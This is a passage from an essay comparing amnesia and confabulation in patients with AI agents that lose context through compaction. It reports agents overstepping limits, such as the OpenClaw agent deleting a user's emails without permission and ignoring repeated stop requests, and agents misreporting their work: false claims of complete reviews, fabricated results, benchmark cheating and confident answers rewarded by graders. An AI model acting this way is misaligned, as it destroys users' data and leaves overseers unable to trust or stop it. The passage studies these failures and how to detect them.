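Damage to the prefrontal cortex can produce the opposite pattern, in which people know what to do but fail to think of it at the right moment. *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients* describes two such patients who had to carry out actions after a set time. G.P. never started an action without prompting, but once the examiner prompted him, he performed 15 actions correctly, about the same as people without brain damage. V.B. only once remembered that something was due, but could recall most of the actions.

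### Intentions that remain in the context

An agent without memory should resemble the Korsakoff patients, because it loses the intention when it loses the context. While the intention is still in the context, a language model can behave more like G.P.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which a user mentions a fact early on and later does something that makes it urgent. For example, the user says that a cello is in the trunk of a taxi and, after a long discussion of other things, announces that they have arrived. A good assistant would remind them about the cello. The researchers also used the same conversation to ask the model directly where the cello was. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered direct questions like this correctly at least 98% of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Its rate of unprompted reminders fell from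 over 90% in the shortest conversations to under 40% in the longest, so it often failed to use information that it could still find when asked.

In tasks like the cello example, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to give the right reminder if the user asked for one. In ordinary conversations, it did so 57.4% of the time when the user only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user also asked in general terms for a warning. With 40,000 tokens of conversation, the rates fell to 31.5% and 80.6%.

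Newer models with more time to reason do much better, but they also give needless reminders. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gave the right reminder in 92.6% of tasks at 40,000 tokens, yet it also gave one in 60% of the conversations in which the user had already dealt with the problem. The patients in the space-bar experiment could have caught every apple by pressing the bar for every object, so a count of successful reminders is of little use without a count of false alarms.

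*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test for people called Virtual Week. An agent goes through seven simulated days and has to carry out 81 tasks at the right moments while choosing among everyday activities. The score, called F1, is 100% if the agent performs every task on time and never acts when nothing is due. Eight models averaged 60.0% without special help, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, reached 78.9%. The agents carried out 44.6% of the tasks they had learned about on an earlier day.

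The agents missed some tasks largely because they didn't check for new information, rather than because they forgot what to do. They could see the time or new email only if they chose to check, and in every set-up they carried out at most 17% of the tasks whose cue appeared in a source other than the clock. An agent that never opens its email won't know that an appointment has become available, even if it remembers that it should book one. Periodically prompting the agents to check these sources helped with such tasks but also led to many mistimed actions.

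Models can even miss an instruction in the prompt they are answering. In *Did You Forget What I Asked* (2026), Mittal gave three models formatting instructions, such as ending with a required phrase, along with a separate problem to solve. Compliance was 2 to 21% lower than in prompts without the problem. The drop was largest for instructions about how to end the answer, and instructions to avoid something were almost unaffected.

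### Instructions lost in compaction

Compaction can remove an intention. In the best-known case, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It began deleting messages, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

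Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reported that it removed hundreds of messages, some of which were only archived. Willison describes a screenshot that includes a command to delete everything older than 15 February except those on a list of messages to keep.

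The cause is also less certain than the usual retelling suggests. The explanation is Yue's own, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she hadn't fully worked out what happened. She had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one. The screenshot also shows that she told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. The agent may have ignored messages that were in its context, or the scaffold may have held them back until it had finished. The agent later told Yue that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but her question may have brought the rule back into its context.

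In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on them. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, a summary replaced it, and the agent received a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before this compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

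The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was kept (8%). This fits the second prediction. But forgetting was not the whole problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the researchers restated the rule immediately after compaction. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Such a summary gives the agent a false record of what the user wanted, which may be harder to correct than a missing one.

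In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different user instructions into long contexts and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, only 17% did, although this figure includes two crude compaction methods that kept almost none. Instructions were much less likely to survive in longer contexts. In one set, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer did at 100,000.

More capable models still lose instructions, some kinds much more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In Mittal's experiment, where nothing was lost from the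 context, instructions to avoid something were the most reliably followed. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that an agent that keeps breaking prohibitions after compaction has probably lost them, rather than failed to follow instructions still in its context.

Prohibitions are vulnerable because they usually leave no trace outside the context. An agent can tell from its files which features it has built, and often which are missing, but not that the user told it to leave a certain folder alone. Losses also accumulate, because each new summary draws on the previous one. On ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, the task begins with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the scaffold's prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints.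 Models differed widely. Over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

These losses hardly affected scores. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at context lengths from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed how often it happened. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning research. Agents in these benchmarks can recover their place by reading their own files, and the tests for the finished program don't check whether the agent still knew the rules. The cheating that the researchers observed began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context, so the loss of the rules did not start it.

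## Made-up accounts of the past

The third prediction is that an agent will confabulate about work it has no record of. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* defines confabulation broadly, as statements or actions that unintentionally conflict with a person's past, present or future situation. Only a narrower sense, a false account of the speaker's own past, applies to agents.

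A confabulating patient believes the account, whereas a liar knows it is false and someone who guesses knows it is a guess. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, so the practical test for an agent is whether its account matches the record of what it did. This test also separates confabulation from false statements about the world, such as a wrong date for a battle. If an agent reports running tests it never ran, a log of its commands can prove that its account of its own past is wrong.

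### What patients say happened

Confabulation is called provoked when it is a response to a question, and healthy people sometimes do it too. Patients may also confabulate spontaneously, without any prompting, and act on what they say. During a test session, one patient said he had to go and buy clothes, then tried to leave his hospital room because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs. According to Kopelman, spontaneous confabulation in Korsakoff syndrome usually subsides within nine months to three years, but many patients still confabulate briefly when questioned.

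Most confabulations are plausible. In the studies that the 2015 review draws on, fewer than 5% were bizarre. A patient known as M.G. told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed M.G.'s symptoms and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

Kopelman gave the Confabulation Battery, a set of questions, to the 61-year-old Korsakoff patient who had kept to an old rule when sorting cards. Some questions are about the person's own life and others are about general knowledge. For a few, such as what the person did on a particular day many years ago, the normal answer is "I don't know". The table compares his false answers with those of two patients who had damage in only one of the two relevant brain regions, and with the average for two healthy people.

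| Subject of the question | Korsakoff patient | Patient with temporal lobe damage | Patient with frontal lobe damage | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the person's life | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present time and place | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts about the person's life | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Events nobody would remember | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Facts hardly anyone would know | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

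The Korsakoff patient made more errors about events in his life than about anything else. The healthy people were wrong about general knowledge more often than he was, but never about events they should have remembered. Confabulation is therefore more than a tendency to give wrong answers.

Many of his false answers had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, which was about 30 years out of date. Other patients describe a habit as something they did recently. When a doctor asks what they did yesterday, patients who have been in hospital for weeks often say they went to work or had dinner at home as usual. The 2015 review calls these "habits confabulations" and finds that they are by far the most common type.

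### Why amnesia alone does not cause it

Confabulating patients generally say "I don't know" when asked what they did on 13 March 1985, as healthy people do. This counts against the old explanation that patients fill gaps in their memory to avoid embarrassment, since they would then invent an answer whenever their memory failed. Kopelman's patient was an exception and gave false answers to five questions of this kind.

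Other researchers think that confabulation results from a failure to check memories against present reality. A patient might remember an old job and accept it as current because the process that would normally reject the memory is damaged. This process seems to depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes. In one version of the theory, the brain filters out irrelevant memories 200 to 300 milliseconds after they arise. According to the 2015 review, that is probably too short a time to verify a memory of last night's dinner. The review also notes that some people with frontal damage don't confabulate and some confabulators have no frontal damage. Researchers have linked confabulation to damage in more than 20 brain areas.

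The review's own explanation is that patients confuse repeated events with unique ones. In one experiment, people studied items that appeared either once or four times. Patients who confabulated tended to treat the repeated items as if they had appeared only once, but patients who had amnesia without confabulation did not. This could explain why a patient who has eaten dinner at home thousands of times reports doing so yesterday. It explains M.G.'s story about his friend less well, because there is no evidence that M.G. had ever accompanied anyone to a neurology ward.

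In all these theories, memory loss alone doesn't explain confabulation; something else must produce the false account or fail to block it. The review argues that people who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can't confabulate, because the hippocampus places an event in a person's own past. Some people with inflammation of the hippocampus do confabulate, but part of their hippocampus had survived.

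A language model can produce a plausible account of past work with or without a record of it, and it will output "I don't know" only if its training has made that answer likely. If an agent behaves like the patients who report their habits, then when asked about work no longer in its context, it will probably report whatever is usual for such work, for example that the tests passed or that a program uses the standard settings.

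### Hangman without a secret word

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. A language model is poorly suited to host the game because ordinary chat systems discard its private reasoning after each reply. The model may choose a word while writing its first message, but when it writes the second, it has only the visible conversation.

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, proved that such a host can't guarantee both secrecy and consistency. Its reply $y_t$ depends only on the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's latest guess, $x_t$:

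$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t).$$

Suppose the host has shown six blanks and the player asks whether there is an A. The answer should be yes if the word is GALAXY and no if it is JUNGLE. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model has the same probability of saying yes, and that probability can't be right for both words. A model that always picks the same word could still answer consistently, because it would choose that word again on every turn. This may partly explain why models without memory sometimes succeed.

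To test this, a simple program played four turns against a model, then the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that also fitted the clues. The model passed if it had kept the word secret until then, confirmed the word it revealed and rejected the other four. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

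| What the model could keep | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the visible conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Memories retrieved by one of four existing systems | 0–6 | 6–14 | 2–6 | 2–8 |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private notes that it updated when it chose to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private notes rewritten after every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

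The retrieval systems didn't help because they stored what the player and host had said, such as the rules and the guessed letters, but not the word. A private note containing the word was usually enough. These notes were typically under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret diagnosis. Rewriting private notes after every turn raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3 32B's only from 12% to 18%. The smaller Qwen model often gave the diagnosis away.

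The experiment clearly shows that a model gives an unreliable account of its earlier choice when it has no record of that choice. It is weaker evidence that models tend to invent an account rather than admit they have no record, because the model had to answer with exactly one English word when asked to reveal its word, and with only yes or no when asked about candidates. Even with these limits, GPT-OSS 20B usually rejected every candidate, including the word it had revealed, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in the same position, which is closer to confabulation.

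Baldelli and colleagues also played the word-guessing game with three commercial chatbots in November 2025, without restricting their answers. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all said they had thought of a word, then answered a question about the letter A. A summary of Gemini's reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY on the first turn. On the second, it treated the word as JUNGLE and told the player there was no A. When the player asked the chatbots to be honest and explained what to admit, all three admitted that they had no stored word. Since the player had invited them to play, their earlier answers could have been pretence, and GPT-5.1 described them as role-play.

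### Accounts of work lost in compaction

When a model is free to say that it has lost something, it sometimes does. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a list of 2,000 facts about invented drugs, had it compress the list to about a thirty-seventh of its length, and then asked it about 20 of the facts. It answered eight questions correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other twelve. It made nothing up, which counts against the prediction. But twelve cases are so few that a model that invented answers a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of inventing none. The questions also gave the model little basis for guessing, because an invented drug has no usual strength.

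The result was different where a usual answer existed. Zahn and Chana placed 20 unusual decisions in a long conversation about a software project, such as allowing seven retries instead of the normal three. After three rounds of compaction, the model kept an average of 46% of them. They report that it carried on with full confidence, using ordinary defaults in place of the decisions it had lost. This resembles the patient who reports dinner at home, although the researchers tested whether the model still followed the decisions and didn't ask it to describe the earlier conversation.

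In another experiment, an agent gave a false account of what it had found. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a session in which a user wanted to copy text with the mouse without picking up stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, which ran on the small model Qwen3.8-27B, found that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so. It recorded the decision only in its private reasoning, which compaction then removed. It later built a workaround and told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

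The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its original approach in all 15 runs. When a standard summary replaced the history, the agent did so in only 13 of 35 runs. In most of the runs where it changed course after compaction, the agent ended up falsely believing that the original approach was impossible.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra did worse when it took over the same session, abandoning the approach in all 20 runs with standard summaries. Every summary described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copy function. The model misreported an unfinished plan this way because it wrote the summaries without being shown the private reasoning.

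Woolford and Suzuki got better results with their own compaction program, which keeps everything the agent has visibly written. Even a version without access to the private reasoning kept GPT-6.1 Terra on course in 14 of 20 runs. This is good evidence that the loss of the record caused the false account. But the researchers chose the session because it had gone wrong, so we can't tell from it how common such accounts are.

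### False reports with the record intact

Agents also misreport work that is still in their context. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 recent models to review collections of files and report how thorough their review had been. The files were small enough to fit in each model's context window. A file counted as reviewed if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

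By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The false claims mattered to the user because agents that made them missed 58.2% of the faults the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

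A lack of memory can't explain these claims, because the agent could have checked its own list of opened files. In one part of the study, some agents did lack a full record of the work, because they handed some of it to subagents, which are separate copies that work in their own contexts and send back a report. When the researchers required agents to use subagents, more of the reviews were complete, but among the incomplete ones, the share that misled the user rose for Claude models and stayed near 100% for GPT models.

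Misreports are also common in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the task. Not all of these are false accounts of the past, because an agent can be right about what it did but wrong about what its work would achieve. In one case, an agent made a change that it said would make sure certain database tables existed, but the new code discarded every instruction that would have created a table.

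Research agents give clearer examples. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that about 80% of the cases inspected in MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contained fabricated or invalid experimental results. Another study found 114 failures of research integrity, most of which involved agents reporting work they had never done or numbers that contradicted their own records.

There is no clear sign that newer models admit gaps more often. Smyth and colleagues found that more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead the user about an incomplete review. Differences between developers were larger. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 41% of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6-luna in 4%. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour. That share could have grown because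 other kinds of misbehaviour became rarer, even if agents didn't misreport more often.

### Rewards for confident answers

The main rival explanation is that training teaches models to give confident answers. Suppose a grader awards one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deducts $c$ points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its average score is

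$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero when $p > c/(1+c)$. If wrong answers cost nothing, any guess with a chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Baldelli and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kalai and others to argue that training favours bluffing over admitting ignorance.

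Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with reports of work. On an easy task, an agent can earn its reward by doing the work and saying so. A long or tedious task takes much more effort, but claiming to have finished it is just as easy. A grader who can't tell whether the work was done will reward the claim, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits it stopped early.

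They did not test this directly, but OpenAI's experience with its 2025 model o3 supports it. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. The company reported fewer such claims after training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The improvement apparently didn't extend to every kind of task, since the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

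Language models may make up accounts of the past because they have been trained not to admit ignorance. Graders can penalise such admissions directly, and training then makes them less likely. A similar explanation of confabulation in patients, that they fill gaps in memory to avoid embarrassment, is poorly supported.

But rewards don't explain everything. In the Hangman experiment, a short private note raised GPT-OSS 120B's score from 12% to 98%, although the model's training was the same with or without the note. Also, some false accounts don't make the agent look successful. The coding agent wrongly reported that a good approach was impossible, and the model that forgot about the seven retries gained nothing by going back to three. Both errors better fit the prediction that agents replace lost information with something ordinary.

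Lost records and badly designed rewards probably both lead agents to make up accounts of their past work. Without a record, an agent can't give a reliable account, and its training affects whether it admits this. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same agent an open question about its earlier work, with and without the record, and letting it answer that it doesn't know. Repeating the test with models trained under different penalties for wrong answers would show how much each cause matters.

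A user can catch many false reports, whatever their cause, by comparing them with a log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to make this comparison, guided by a list of common kinds of misreport. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising accurate and inaccurate reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

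## Learning from mistakes that are not remembered

People with amnesia learn poorly by trial and error. In *When implicit learning fails*, Baddeley and Wilson (1994) taught people words by showing them opening letters that could begin many different words. In one condition, people guessed before they learned the answer, and in the other, the researchers gave the answer straight away to prevent wrong guesses. Over nine tests, people did better if they had learned without guessing, and the benefit was especially large for those with amnesia. According to Page, Wilson and colleagues, in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, all 16 amnesic participants learned better this way.

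Psychologists call the method errorless learning, and therapists soon adopted it for people with memory impairments. It is relevant to agents because they also make mistakes they later don't remember.

### Why a wrong guess does harm

Suppose the answer is a word starting with BL, and someone guesses BLEAK before being told it is BLIND. Saying BLEAK and hearing BLIND make both words come to mind more easily the next time. A person with a normal memory can recall that BLEAK was wrong and reject it. To a person with amnesia, both words come to mind equally easily, and they can't remember the lesson to tell which one was the mistake. Baddeley and Wilson therefore proposed that a major function of explicit memory (conscious recollection) is to eliminate errors.

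In 1998, Hunkin and colleagues proposed instead that preventing errors helps whatever explicit memory a patient has left. They found a benefit when patients tried to recall a word from its first two letters, but none when patients filled in the missing letters of a word, a task meant to measure implicit memory. Page and colleagues object that the second task couldn't have shown a benefit. If the answer was ARTIST and the patient had wrongly guessed ARCHES and ARROWS, only ARTIST would fit the pattern "– – T – S –", so the wrong guesses could not interfere.

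Page and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the first, 23 people with memory impairments learned words with and without guessing. Both the severely and the moderately impaired did better without guessing. In the second, people could tell the words they had learned from new ones, but not reliably from their own earlier wrong guesses. The severely impaired group also had almost no memory of the setting in which they had seen a word.

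These results support Baddeley and Wilson's explanation, because people with hardly any explicit memory still benefited. They don't rule out a smaller role for explicit memory. In the first experiment, the benefit looked larger in the moderately impaired group, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Barbara Wilson is an author of both papers, so these results are not independent evidence in the dispute.

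### How H.D. learned two jobs

H.D., a clerk at a large company in Toronto, developed severe amnesia in 1980 after encephalitis. In tests, she could recall nothing of a story or drawing after half an hour. Her employer moved her to a simpler job, but in 1986 it decided to end that job, and she could stay only if she learned a new one. Glisky and Schacter trained her to enter data into a computer (*Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Organic Amnesia*, 1987).

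They used the method of vanishing cues. In their earlier work on computer vocabulary, for example, a patient saw the definition "to store information on a disk" and tried to type the command, SAVE. If the patient didn't know it, the computer showed S, then SA, then SAV, until the patient typed the right word. On the next attempt it showed one letter fewer than the patient had needed last time, and so on until the patient needed none. The method limits errors but doesn't prevent them, since a patient can still type a wrong word before the letters appear. It was designed to use priming, which amnesia leaves intact.

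H.D.'s first job was to copy numbers from cards where customers had recorded readings from rented photocopiers. She had to learn which numbers belonged in which columns of a display, and which numbers to ignore. The training program explained this in 28 sentences, each with a missing word. On her first attempt she needed 60 letter cues and almost an hour, and the researchers seriously doubted whether they should continue. By the end of the sixth session she needed no cues.

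Further practice cut her time for each card from about 63 seconds to 14, similar to that of experienced clerks. She was slower when she started the actual job, but by her third month she needed about 10 seconds. She still couldn't describe the work to her colleagues, except to say that it involved a computer. Her general memory had not improved either, with a score of 65 on a standard memory scale before the training and 63 after it.

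The second job was much harder. In *Extending the Limits of Complex Learning in Organic Amnesia*, Glisky and Schacter (1989) taught her to handle 11 types of document, which required more than 250 pieces of information. A page with "invoice" printed in the corner could be an invoice, a shipping ticket, a payment or an order, so she had to check other features. The first part of the training had 50 incomplete sentences, and her first run through them took about 80 minutes and 87 letter cues. By the end of the ninth session she could complete them all without cues in about 20 minutes. Training then stopped for five months while she learned a temporary job, and when she returned she needed only five cues.

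Training for this job took hundreds of hours over several months. Her performance continued to improve after she started work:

| Week at work | Documents entered | Errors | Average seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 979 | 60 | 48.6 |
| 3 | 1,031 | 39 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 1,671 | 16 | 23.6 |

H.D.'s error rate fell from about 6% to 1%, and the company employed her full-time. But for those five weeks, an experimenter sat with her and prompted her to correct each mistake when she made it, so she didn't have to remember which entries had been wrong.

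### What H.D. could not easily learn

People with amnesia often learn rigidly. In earlier laboratory studies by Glisky and Schacter, H.D. and other patients did much worse when the test differed even slightly from the training. The researchers therefore chose a first job for H.D. that required no problem-solving and taught her every step explicitly, because they assumed she could not work out anything for herself.

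She turned out to be more flexible than that. The zero key on the company's keyboard was one place away from its position in the laboratory, which caused errors at first, but she had adapted by the third day. She had more trouble with some special keys that she rarely needed. She still required prompting with them in the third month, and managed without help only after the researchers wrote another training program for those keys.

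In the second job, she applied the rules to 240 documents she had never seen and made few errors. At work, she could still process new documents, but more slowly. The researchers gave her a tray where she could leave documents that fitted none of the rules for someone else. They had to remind her about the tray for several days, but within two or three weeks she was using it without reminders. Nobody without amnesia went through the same training, so it is unclear how much of the slowing was due to her amnesia and how much to the work being unfamiliar.

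### Whether a person who cannot remember is employable

Herd claims that someone who can't learn is hardly employable for knowledge work. H.D.'s case counts against this claim for jobs that are fixed and can be specified completely. She did data entry, one of Herd's examples, at a professional speed and with fewer errors each week, though she could barely say what her job was.

However, H.D. could still learn, though slowly, through abilities that her illness had spared and perhaps with some help from her remaining explicit memory. Her amnesia was also less severe than Henry Molaison's, and Glisky and Schacter did not know whether he could have learned the same job. She also had excellent concentration and showed little perseveration, so many people with amnesia would probably have done worse.

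The case supports Herd's claim as it applies to jobs that change. Glisky and Schacter thought their training would work only for repetitive jobs with simple parts, where they could teach everything explicitly and the work made no continuing demands on memory. Few employers would pay for hundreds of hours of training and five weeks of individual supervision, and they would have to pay for more whenever the rules changed. H.D. also couldn't return to the clerk's job she had held at the same company for nine years before her illness.

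An agent needs far less preparation for a fixed job. A developer can put the rules for all 11 document types into its standing instructions, and the agent can use them from the start of every session. Every copy of the agent can use the same instructions, so the developer writes them only once.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model's weights further on examples of a particular job, is closer to what H.D. went through. It can give a model a lasting skill without a record of the individual lessons. We can't infer from H.D.'s case whether a fine-tuned model would be as rigid as patients were in the laboratory, because the two kinds of learning work very differently.

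Instructions and fine-tuning prepare an agent for the job as someone understood it beforehand. If the company introduced a twelfth type of document, H.D. might, with prompting, slowly learn to handle it. A memoryless agent could work it out within one session, perhaps after a user corrected it, but it would need the same correction in the next session.

### The same mistake in every session

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small test of this, using a software project with two login modules that looked equally suitable. The team had decided to use only one of them, but nothing in the code showed which. Agents in a new session without memory chose the wrong module every time, while those with a stored note of the decision always chose the right one. The results were the same for a frontier model and for Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, with five trials each.

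The agents without memory called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed. All ten guesses were wrong, which would happen only about once in a thousand such experiments if each guess were a coin toss. Both models therefore probably leaned towards the same module each time. A missing record is especially harmful for an agent with fixed weights because a consistent leaning can lead it to make the same wrong choice in every session, whereas random guesses would sometimes be right.

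These results support the prediction that agents without memory will not correct their errors. But the test was especially easy for an agent with memory, because a single missing fact caused the mistake and a short note supplied that fact. Stored lessons also help with more varied mistakes, though the improvement is smaller. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent avoided 9.7% of 185 past mistakes in all three later attempts without stored lessons, and 18.9% with them.

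Sometimes a written record doesn't stop agents from repeating a mistake. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes agents that run machine-learning experiments on their own. In one system, training a model for 100 passes through its data made it fit that data too closely and perform badly on new data. The agents tried this at least six times over several runs, although the project's instruction file told them not to test it again. They justified each new attempt by claiming that the circumstances were different.

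That reasoning can be correct, since a setting that fails with one design may work with another, but it becomes less plausible after several failures. The paper lists the lack of lasting memory of failed experiments as one cause. But if the agents had the instruction file in their context, forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A record can also preserve a mistake. In *SEAR* (2026), an agent stored a faulty test of success as a fact, and every later session inherited it.

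### Mistakes that stay in the context

A patient's wrong guesses make later mistakes more likely. An agent's mistakes can do the same within a session, because the text of each mistake stays in the context, but they can't once the session ends.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each word. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

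The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models became. Increasing model size didn't solve the problem. Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They think it happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a series of errors, another error is likely.

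Suppose, as an illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and its first error raises this to 5% for the rest of the task. Over 100 steps, its chance of making no errors is still about 37%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5. The higher error rate therefore matters most in tasks where an agent could recover from one error, such as repairing a program, and makes little difference if a single error ruins the task.

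Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The models' accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewarded them for solving problems may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. They may also have approached each turn afresh because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. Asking models to check their earlier answers was less effective. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and some made arithmetic errors during the check.

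Some later models show a similar effect. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the answers appeared to be the model's own, accuracy fell by an average of 36% on coding problems and 37% on questions about geometric shapes. The coding result is less representative because the researchers used only problems that each model had failed on its first attempt. In both tests, nobody told the model that the earlier answers were wrong, so, like the patients in the guessing experiments, it had nothing to mark them as mistakes.

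The researchers also tested seven small open-weight models on four-option science questions, planting a randomly chosen wrong option as the model's earlier answer. When this answer appeared ten times, at least 75% of each model's wrong answers matched it, compared with the third expected if the models had picked evenly among the three wrong options. Training small models on conversations with planted mistakes made them more resistant to such mistakes, but didn't reliably help them correct their own wrong answers over several attempts.

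These findings don't contradict the result for reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 doesn't reason at length before it answers and the researchers limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens. Neither study included the strongest reasoning models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still make more errors after seeing their own earlier ones.

Agents continue after mistakes they have noticed. Rahman and colleagues found that, among runs with a mistake, the agent kept acting without correcting it in 72.6%, and its reasoning never flagged the error in 38.5%. So in at least a third of these runs, the agent flagged the mistake and still didn't fix it. This doesn't show that seeing the first mistake caused later ones, because a hard task could lead to many mistakes independently.

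A new session removes the bad examples from the context. Nam and colleagues mention that users sometimes get a working solution this way after many failed attempts. In such cases an agent benefits from having no memory. But a new session helps only if the history was causing the mistake. If the cause is a missing fact or a tendency in the model's weights, as it probably was with the login modules, the agent will make the same mistake again.

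### Marking a mistake or hiding it

Baddeley and Wilson's explanation has two parts. A mistake leaves a trace, and people with amnesia have nothing to mark the trace as wrong. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the two parts separately in six very small language models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights. Each model saw a failed tool call in its context, followed by an error message. Gumaan then compared the probability that the model would write the same call again with the probability before the attempt:

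$$\log \frac{P(\text{call after the failure})}{P(\text{call before the attempt})} = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{sem}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$ is the change from adding the call to the context with a neutral reply that doesn't reveal whether the call worked, and $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply. If a model learned from the failure, the sum would be negative.

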